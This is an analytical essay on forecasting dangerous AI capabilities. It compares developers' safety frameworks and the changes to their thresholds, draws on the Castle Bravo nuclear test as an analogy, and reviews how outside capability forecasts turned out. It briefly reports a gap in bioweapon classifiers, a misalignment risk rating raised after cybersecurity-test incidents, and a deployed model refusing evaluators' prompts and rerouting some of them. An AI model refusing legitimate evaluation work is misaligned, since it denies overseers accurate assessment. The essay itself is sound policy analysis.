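OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards.

Both companies made these decisions after testing existing models, but when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards. It applied them three months later. This is one of very few published predictions about a dangerous threshold that anyone can compare with the outcome. But Anthropic gave no percentage and decided for itself whether the safeguards were necessary, so the result is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

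Early safeguards are useful only if they run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had a gap from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. Although Anthropic had acted early, the contractor chats had less protection than the company believed.

### From safety levels to risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Previously it had to decide whether each model needed a particular level of safeguards, so its staff designed tests to show whether a model was above or below a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models after allowing for safeguards. It still has to discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, but less depends on the answer. The new policy also drops the requirement to make informal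 forecasts between rounds of testing.

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It had also come to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid.

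Another reason is that strict commitments can distort measurement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that crossing a higher threshold would have obliged Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed. The same incentive applies to forecasts, because staff who predict that the next model will cross a threshold are in effect asking their company to spend a lot of money or pause. Removing these obligations should make their assessments more honest, but it also means that the company is required to do less when they find a problem.

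Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, which had an exception if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They value the extra transparency, particularly about models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

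### What the 2026 assessments rest on

Anthropic has been fairly open about how weak some of its evidence has become. Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new policy, scored close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests. That left Anthropic with trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which it called "inherently subjective". Late in testing, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

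*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, says the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. The company also acknowledged that some capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

When tests are saturated, the developer needs a larger margin because it is less sure how far a model is from a higher threshold. If this uncertainty raises the standard deviation from five months to eight, the required margin grows from 11 months to 16.

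Anthropic has at least once made this kind of allowance without a formula. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Raising a risk rating because the evidence is less certain is sensible, but "low" covers such a wide range that outsiders can't tell how large the adjustment was.

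The unreleased "Model 2" also shows why a margin in general capability may not protect against an unexpected gain in a particular skill. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for internal research and didn't try to make it good at everything. If so, a developer that watched only the general index would have missed a large gain on a test much more closely related to the threshold.

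### Duties to forecast

Other developers have made similar promises, mostly about testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also included forecasting how risks would develop, to give the company time to prepare safeguards. The 2025 revision relies mainly on measuring what models can do. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. Advance warning is especially valuable for the Critical level because, without it, a developer may learn only after training a model that it needed safeguards during training.

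In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its "early warning" tests have an alert level below the real threshold. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the threshold before the next round of tests, which is the same reasoning as in the calculation above. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking, and Google gave a useful warning, though without a probability, that later versions might reach the threshold within the next few months.

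The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also include a safety margin that allows for later capability improvements and testing errors. They may go ahead with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

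| Framework | What the developer has to predict | When it has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Informally, how test results will change before the next full round | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of post-training |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No regular forecast | Risk Reports every three to six months, with updates for much more capable models |
| OpenAI, 2023 | How risks will develop, to gain time for safeguards | Every doubling of effective compute |
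| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Whether a model might reach a threshold before the next round | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | When the company will have a model in a higher risk tier | At points that the company defines and justifies |

None of these frameworks requires a forecast before training in the strict sense used here. The European duty comes closest, but a company could fulfil it by giving a range of dates, without predicting how any particular model will perform. The estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and companies don't have to publish them in full. No developer appears to have published an estimate with dates and probabilities that outsiders could score. The Code calls on companies to consider how accurate similar past assessments were, so the AI Office may eventually be able to check their record.

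### What caution costs

With an eleven-month margin, a developer usually acts long before it has to. If it adds safeguards, they block some requests from legitimate scientists, make systems slower and more expensive, and require work from many teams. Anthropic needed contributions from across the company to make its classifiers hard to evade, and wrongly blocked customers complained or asked for exemptions.

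Pausing is a far greater burden. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that models at that level would need protection against theft by governments, which the company didn't think it could achieve so soon without pausing, perhaps for years. If the models were two years from crossing the thresholds, an eleven-month margin would have required the protection to be ready within thirteen months.

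A developer can use different margins for different responses. Extra tests and closer monitoring need few resources and are easy to reverse, so they can begin a year or more below the threshold. A pause could wait until the evidence is stronger. For example, if a developer accepted a 20% chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed before pausing, the same formula would give a margin of about seven months. But some protections, such as security against a determined state, take so long to build that a developer who waits for strong evidence will have them too late.

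A developer that pauses alone may reduce the total risk very little, which is some reason not to pause while competitors continue. This argument is weaker against early safeguards, because a company can adopt them and still compete. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Moving the threshold

A margin also offers little protection if the company can move the threshold when a model gets near it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer will change the line or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, and he thinks their main release decisions have been good so far.

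Anthropic's policy on new biological and chemical weapons gives him some support, because the company rewrote a threshold after admitting that its models might literally have crossed it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" groups such as well-supported expert teams. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview, like many other models, already did so by making such teams more productive. It said it had not meant this, and judged that the model was below the threshold. Seven weeks later it changed the wording, so that to reach the threshold a model now has to substitute for scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to the real danger. It is also stricter in one respect, because it covers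 weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old wording covered only much worse ones.

The threshold for automating AI research changed even more often. Until 2026 the lower of two thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February the company replaced both with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April it specified that a model would meet this threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

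In July, Anthropic changed the baseline for the doubling. Suppose AI capabilities have never improved by more than 14 points a year for long without significant help from AI. Other sources of progress then shrink, so that the rate without AI would be 6 points, but help from AI keeps it at 14. Under the April wording, progress has more than doubled, because the comparison is with 6. The July wording also requires a rate of 28 points a year, double the fastest sustained rate of the past. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect AI progress speeding itself up, and that a steady rate might stay steady. That is a fair argument, but it means that AI could account for more than half of progress without meeting this part of the threshold.

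Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their thresholds. The first versions were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet, and a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to adopt strict ones. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse, especially when the company changes the wording close to an important decision. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its stronger security had to stop, and eight days later it applied that security to Opus 4.

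Outside review helps a little. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and the trust that oversees the company can now demand such reviews, though it did not ask for one in August. Otherwise, the current policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report. A simpler safeguard would be to assess each new model under both the old and new wording of a threshold for a year after any change. If the results differed, everyone could see that the threshold had moved and decide whether the reason was good enough.

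## Castle Bravo and other weapons that surprised their designers

Before AI developers, nuclear weapons designers set safety margins around something they couldn't forecast well. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield (the energy of the explosion) of about 6 megatons, or 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. They tested five more devices in the series by mid-May, and most of those yield forecasts were wrong too.

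The usual account of Bravo, in which experts overlooked a single fact about nuclear physics and were completely surprised, is doubtful on both points.

### The forecast and its upper limit

Before Bravo, the United States had tested one full-scale hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, in November 1952. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Mike's designers expected 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and it produced 10.4. But Mike weighed 80,000 pounds, filled a three-storey building and needed refrigeration, while Bravo used a solid fuel that the country had never tried at full scale. The accurate prediction for Mike was therefore less reason to trust the prediction for Bravo than it seemed.

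The designers of Castle Bravo thought its most likely yield was 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. On 18 February 1954 they also sent the test commanders an upper limit, which they did not expect the bomb to reach but wanted safety planners to allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the designers thought the maximum could be as large as the 15 megatons that Bravo produced. The 6-megaton estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 2.5, but the result was within the range the designers had considered possible.

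The organisers sensibly based the protection of people on the maximum possible yield and the protection of equipment on the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had told his staff in December to plan for an even higher maximum, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. But the rule doesn't seem to have covered the aircraft flown to study the explosion's effects. They were positioned for a yield of about 12 megatons, and the blast damaged a B-36 bomber.

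### Fallout on Rongelap, Utirik and the Lucky Dragon

The upper limit on yield did not protect the people on nearby islands, because the planners had also misjudged the fallout. They had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before the Mike test, but Mike left puzzlingly little measurable fallout. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, they decided to avoid evacuating anyone for Castle.

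Bravo exploded over a coral reef, and the fireball carried pulverised reef high into the atmosphere. Large solid particles fall quickly, so radioactive ash was landing on inhabited atolls to the east within hours. The winds had stayed within the normal error of the weather forecast, although the head of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed a shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet accept that the higher yield made the contamination worse, but argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield, since a smaller explosion would still have made an enormous cloud. A later Castle test with less than half of Bravo's yield produced a cloud of similar height and width.

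The commanders did not learn how serious the fallout was until about thirty hours after the explosion. Mistakes in the radio room had delayed orders for two survey flights by about twelve hours, though by the first evening the commanders already had enough readings to work out that at least one atoll needed evacuating. The Navy evacuated the people of Rongelap on 3 March, two days after the test. Doctors estimated the islanders' external dose at about 130 roentgens, more than thirty times the 3.9 that the organisers allowed their own staff. Many had skin burns, hair loss and low blood counts, and they suffered further illness in later years, especially the children. They went home in 1957, when radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal background. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes the health effects as long-lasting and reports that Rongelap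 became uninhabitable.

The 154 people on Utirik, which was farther away, left on 4 March after receiving an estimated dose of 17 roentgens. They showed no immediate illness and returned in June. The commanders had the ships to evacuate the about 400 people on a third atoll, Ailuk, but chose not to, although they expected a lifetime dose there of nearly 20 roentgens.

A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion. It was outside the official danger area, which was meant to keep foreign observers away and had little to do with radiation. Ash fell on all 23 crew members. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver disease that radiation may have aggravated, while American doctors at the time blamed an infection from his many transfusions. He would not have needed the transfusions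 without the fallout, so this dispute hardly changes who was responsible. Kunkle and Ristvet, who report the American doctors' view, worked for the laboratory that designed Bravo and the defence agency that published their history.

The United States paid Kuboyama's widow about $2,800 and the Japanese government $2 million. It paid nothing to the islanders exposed to Bravo until the mid-1960s.

### The lithium-7 explanation

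Bravo's fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. In the usual explanation, the designers counted on lithium-6 to help the fusion reaction and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but lithium-7 also contributed. This explanation appears in Los Alamos's internal documents and several popular histories.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. Using modern computer models of the explosion, researchers at Los Alamos found that reactions in lithium-7 had not added very much to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with separate software. The explanation seemed plausible because the designers knew little about lithium-7. Scientists' estimate of how readily it reacts in the relevant way rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

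Another test in the series, Union, gives this conclusion some support, because its device contained very little lithium-7 yet yielded about twice the original forecast. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they say this is speculation and that the reason may never be fully understood. They published their conclusion without the detailed calculations, so outsiders can't check it. Still, a conclusion from two laboratories with access to the design is better evidence than a story that people repeated for decades without recalculating the yield.

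Castle Bravo's designers knew its yield almost immediately, but seventy years later nobody can say with confidence why they had predicted less than half of it. This matters for the comparison with AI because the familiar lesson, that one wrong assumption can ruin an otherwise good forecast, depends on knowing which assumption was wrong.

### The other Castle tests

The Castle series is useful because it includes every test, whether or not the result was surprising. The table gives yields in megatons. The first forecasts come from the February 1954 schedule, and the revised ones from a schedule the organisers issued in April.

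| Test, in order | First forecast | Revised forecast | Actual yield | Actual yield compared with first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | None | 15 | 2.5 times |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 times |
| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | About one ninth |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 times |
| Yankee | None for the device tested | 9.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 times the revised forecast |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 times |

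The first schedule listed 8 megatons for Yankee, but that figure was for a different device, which the organisers cancelled because Bravo's success had made it obsolete. Some accounts compare Yankee's yield of 13.5 megatons with that figure, which overstates the prediction error.

The organisers issued the revised schedule after the Romeo and Koon tests. Its figures for those two tests were probably still real forecasts, since nobody who knew that Koon had produced 0.11 megatons would have raised the forecast for Koon to 1.5 megatons.

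After Bravo, the designers raised most of their forecasts. This improved the forecasts for Romeo and Union but worsened the one for Koon, a Livermore design. The designers had forecast between 0.33 and 3.5 megatons for Koon, and it yielded a third of the lower limit. Later analysis traced the failure to a defect specific to that device. A correction based on one surprise therefore worked for some devices but not others, much as Anthropic's trend line needed moving for only some of its 2026 models.

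### Trinity, Grapple and North Korea

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos ran a betting pool on the yield. The bets ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose 300 tons, and Hans Bethe, who led its theoretical work, chose 8,000. The official yield is 21,000 tons, and a more recent analysis puts it nearer 25,000. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, reportedly because he arrived late and few other numbers were left. Some of the bets were probably jokes or superstition, so the pool is poor evidence of what the scientists believed, though it suggests that nobody thought the calculations had settled the yield.

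Britain's first hydrogen bombs, tested in the Grapple series of 1957, initially fell short of the one megaton the government wanted. The first device, in May, produced about 0.3 megatons, and a modified version in June produced only 0.2. A third device, which relied almost entirely on nuclear fission, reached about 0.7. In November, the same team tested a redesigned hydrogen bomb that produced 1.8 megatons, when they had expected about 1.

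Shortly before its first nuclear test, in October 2006, North Korea reportedly told China to expect a yield of about 4,000 tons of TNT. American intelligence later put the actual yield below 1,000 tons. This may be another failed forecast, but the figure was a diplomatic message and not necessarily the designers' best estimate. North Korea may have exaggerated it, or planned for a larger explosion than its engineers privately expected.

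These cases show that weapon designers who understand most of the physics can still misjudge a weapon's yield by a factor of two or more, in either direction. A single wrong assumption explains the Koon error fairly well, but the cause of the Bravo error is uncertain, and nobody outside North Korea knows what its designers assumed, so the cases don't show that a single wrong assumption is the usual cause.

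### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who study catastrophic risks have used Bravo as a warning before. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, cites Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's use of Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling. Their account relied on the lithium-7 explanation, but the general point still holds if the calculation left out or misjudged something else. Applying that point to AI takes more care because weapons and models differ in several ways.

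A weapon's yield is a single physical quantity with an agreed unit. The nearest equivalent for a language model is loss, which developers forecast much more accurately than the Castle designers forecast yield. Dangerous capabilities have no such unit, and a model can be strong at finding software flaws but weak at planning. Bravo's fallout is a better parallel for the problem of forecasting these capabilities. A perfect forecast of the yield would not have protected the people of Rongelap, because the harm also depended on the coral drawn into the explosion, the path of the cloud and the decision not to evacuate the atoll beforehand. Similarly, a safety team can learn little from an accurate forecast of loss about what people could do with the model.

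Surprises in AI can fit roughly on a similar scale. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Claude Mythos Preview's five-month lead over Anthropic's trend is equivalent to about 2.5 times as much compute, and Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the prediction. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that a surprise of Bravo's size is not extraordinary in AI.

Weapon designers used physical theory to calculate what a new device should do, although their calculations were crude in the early 1950s. AI developers have no comparable theory, but they can fit curves to dozens of small models, while the Castle designers had only one full-scale hydrogen device to learn from. Either method can fail when something important changes, as when the Castle designers switched to a solid fuel or when an AI developer adopts a new kind of training.

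Weapon designers got a clear and final answer from each test, because a bomb's yield can't change after it explodes. Instruments designed by the physicist Stirling Colgate recorded Bravo's reaction as it happened, and the measurements were a benchmark for computer simulations for years, according to the *Biographical Memoir of Stirling Colgate* (2020). AI developers rarely get such a final answer, because better tools or more reasoning time can bring out new abilities in a model months after its release.

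AI developers learn more slowly whether their predictions were right, which also gives them an advantage. Nobody could have stopped Bravo's explosion at the predicted 6 megatons, but a developer can test a model partway through training, pause the run, or release the finished model to a few users first. These options help only if the developer looks for the dangerous skill and acts on what it finds. The Castle commanders also had instruments, aircraft and ships in place, yet the people of Rongelap waited two days to be evacuated.

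A nuclear test is hard to hide. Seismometers abroad recorded North Korea's explosion, and outsiders could estimate its yield without seeing the design. After Bravo, American officials refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, but Japanese scientists had samples from the boat, and sensitive details soon appeared in the press. A developer can train a model inside a data centre without producing any comparable signal of what the model can do.

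## Estimating a model from outside the company

Outside analysts, such as safety researchers, rival companies and intelligence services, estimate a model's capabilities without the developer's internal information. They have no instrument for measuring capabilities remotely, so they rely on published test scores, guesses about compute and the trend of earlier models. These methods have tracked the general pace of progress fairly well, with some large errors in both directions. They are much worse at predicting whether one company's next model will be above the trend. Developers have far better evidence, but their leaders' public predictions have not been clearly more accurate than outsiders'.

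### What each side knows

| Evidence | Developer | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial runs | Has all the results, including failures | Sees almost none |
| Training data and design | Knows them exactly | Guesses from papers and staff remarks |
| Compute | Knows it exactly | May be wrong by a factor of several |
| Test scores during training | Can check at any time | Has none |
| Post-training | Has a plan, which may change | Guesses from the last model |
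| Unreleased models | Can test them | Has rumours and occasional announcements |

An outside analyst may have a wider view of the industry, especially if several companies share information in confidence. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier pace when METR included other companies' models.

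Outsiders also have less stake in a model's success than the developer's staff, who may have spent a year on it and whose budgets may depend on how well it does. Employees reportedly expected Orion and Behemoth to perform better than they did. But outside analysts have reputations to protect, particularly if they have publicly predicted very fast or very slow progress.

### From compute to a score

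The most direct method copies what developers do, with guesses in place of measurements:

1. Estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run.
2. Guess how the developer divided the compute between model size and data, and use a published scaling law to predict the loss.
3. Convert the loss into a benchmark score, using the results of older models.

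Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run achieves 35% of that speed. The total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the analyst is wrong about the number of chips by a factor of 2, the training time by 1.5 and the speed by 1.3, all in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of almost four. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, four times as much compute lowers the loss of a model the size of Chinchilla by about 0.05. On the steep curve used earlier to illustrate loss errors, that drop would raise a score from 35% to 63%.

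The outsider who published predictions for GPT-4 a month before its release used roughly this method. The compute forecast was 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a later outside estimate was about four times that. The forecast for MMLU was 79.4%, which was about 8% too low in relative terms, since GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Comparing mistakes is more informative near the top of a test, and the forecast error rate of 20.6% was about 50% higher than the actual rate of 13.6%. Still, the forecaster correctly predicted a new record, and thought that data from 2020 and 2021 would have supported much the same prediction two years before the release.

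Training compute hasn't become easier to estimate from outside the company. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It cites a speculative figure of about 10²⁷ operations for Mythos Preview, inferred from Anthropic's total computing supply. The long-run trend in training compute gave roughly the same figure, so knowing it would not have given an analyst reason to expect an unusual model.

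### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to fit scaling laws without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 existing base models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

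They first looked for a few underlying factors that could reproduce the eight scores. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is a kind of general ability, the second mostly reflects mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. In a simplified version with one factor, S, the rest of the method uses two formulas:

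S = θ log C + ν

log(p/(1 − p)) = βS + α

C is training compute, and p is the success rate on a harder task. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family, and θ measures how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. The constants β and α are specific to the task and are the same for every family, so an analyst can estimate them from all the models at once.

The first formula fitted well within each family, but efficiency varied a lot between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first factor by about 0.53 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by only 0.14 in OPT, an older family from the same company. If a model succeeds at a task 27% of the time and β is 4, a successor trained with ten times the compute would succeed 75% of the time at Llama 2's efficiency and 39% at OPT's. A developer can learn the successor's efficiency from small runs before training it, but an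 outside analyst has to guess that efficiency or assume it will resemble the last family's.

Ruan and colleagues report that a formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 could precisely predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. They didn't need to know GPT-4's compute, but they did need its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody had before OpenAI trained it. The method is therefore most useful after a company has published some scores, when outsiders can use it to estimate performance on harder tests they haven't run.

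### Extending the trend in time horizons

Many outside forecasts skip compute and extend a trend over time. The best-known trend tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them in less than two hours.

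If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It estimated the time horizon of the best model of March 2025 at about one hour and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about seven hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026, twenty months later. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had by then reached up to 27 hours on newer tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

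The forecast depends heavily on which part of the trend the analyst extends. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave three doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. They are in the first three rows of the table.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon in November 2026, starting from one hour in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (about 7 months) | Long-run average | 7 hours |
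| 185 days | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | First part of 2025 | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's report of November 2026 | 47 hours |

Extrapolating from the faster pace of early 2025 would have given a forecast close to 27 hours. This was risky at the time because it meant setting aside years of data in favor of a few months' worth.

Even this comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks. METR's older tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, so it needed longer ones. The November update also added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same amount of time, 27 hours understates progress on the original scale.

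In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same proportion, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. But the error is not guaranteed to cancel out when the first and last measurements use different sets of tasks.

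Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth in time horizons sped up after March 2025, even though the best models had just moved beyond the easier range, which would have been a good reason to expect slower growth.

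Horizons on test tasks can also be far longer than horizons on a company's real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizon estimates extrapolated from public capability scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the outside estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of the gap is probably due to differences between the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and clearly specified, while real work is messier. Even so, the companies had this evidence before outsiders could use it.

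### How outside forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks. They expected the record on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, and it was about 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored 67.5%. But progress was slower than they predicted on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. The MATH record came from a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, and the forecasters could not have known that Google would train one.

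Outsiders have also expected too much. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that time horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025, if companies scaled up reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work well. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Eight hours was a possibility he took seriously but not necessarily his best guess, so the result doesn't clearly show that his forecast was wrong.

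Ajeya Cotra made a more precise forecast in January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. A month later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast than to the revised one. The new tasks may partly explain this, but she may also have reacted too strongly to one noisy measurement.

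In a rough poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. METR's November figure is between 16 and 32 hours.

| Outside forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| 2021 contest, MATH in June 2022 | About 13% | About 50% |
| 2021 contest, MMLU in June 2022 | 57% | 67.5% |
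| Greenblatt's fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of the year | 24 hours (15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours by November, on new tasks |
| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of the year | Over 100 hours | The same |

Forecasts for a particular model can disagree much more, even when they start from the same evidence. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours. He fitted a line to general capability scores and METR's horizons for 14 earlier reasoning models, which it matched very closely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. The paper's estimate applies Anthropic's highest slope ratio, 4.28, to a two-month period, giving roughly 8.6 months of progress. At one doubling every three months, that multiplies the 12-hour horizon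 of Opus 4.6 by about seven.

That two-month ratio was a poor basis for the calculation. The same author read the chart as showing a jump worth about six months of progress, which would have given 48 hours. METR tested an early version of the model in May but couldn't settle the question, because its tasks didn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

### Whether company leaders did better

Company leaders make many dated public predictions, but they rarely define them precisely enough to score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By the autumn he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. It wasn't true of programming as a whole, and his prediction hadn't specified whose code he meant. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, expected AI smarter than the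 smartest human within about two years. This prediction is even vaguer, but it looks too optimistic. In METR's tests of November 2026, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

Developers did better when they made narrow forecasts from trial runs. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 were probably more accurate than the outsider's, and Anthropic was right in early 2025 that its next model would probably need stronger safeguards. Chief executives may know about such forecasts, but their public statements are a poor guide to what their companies privately expect, because they also want to attract investors, recruits and attention. Outsiders' published numbers and ranges have been more useful than these statements, mainly because people can check them.

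### Degrees of access

Some outside analysts have much more access to a model than others. Members of the public can test a released model, but a different model may answer some of their prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because the system refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8.

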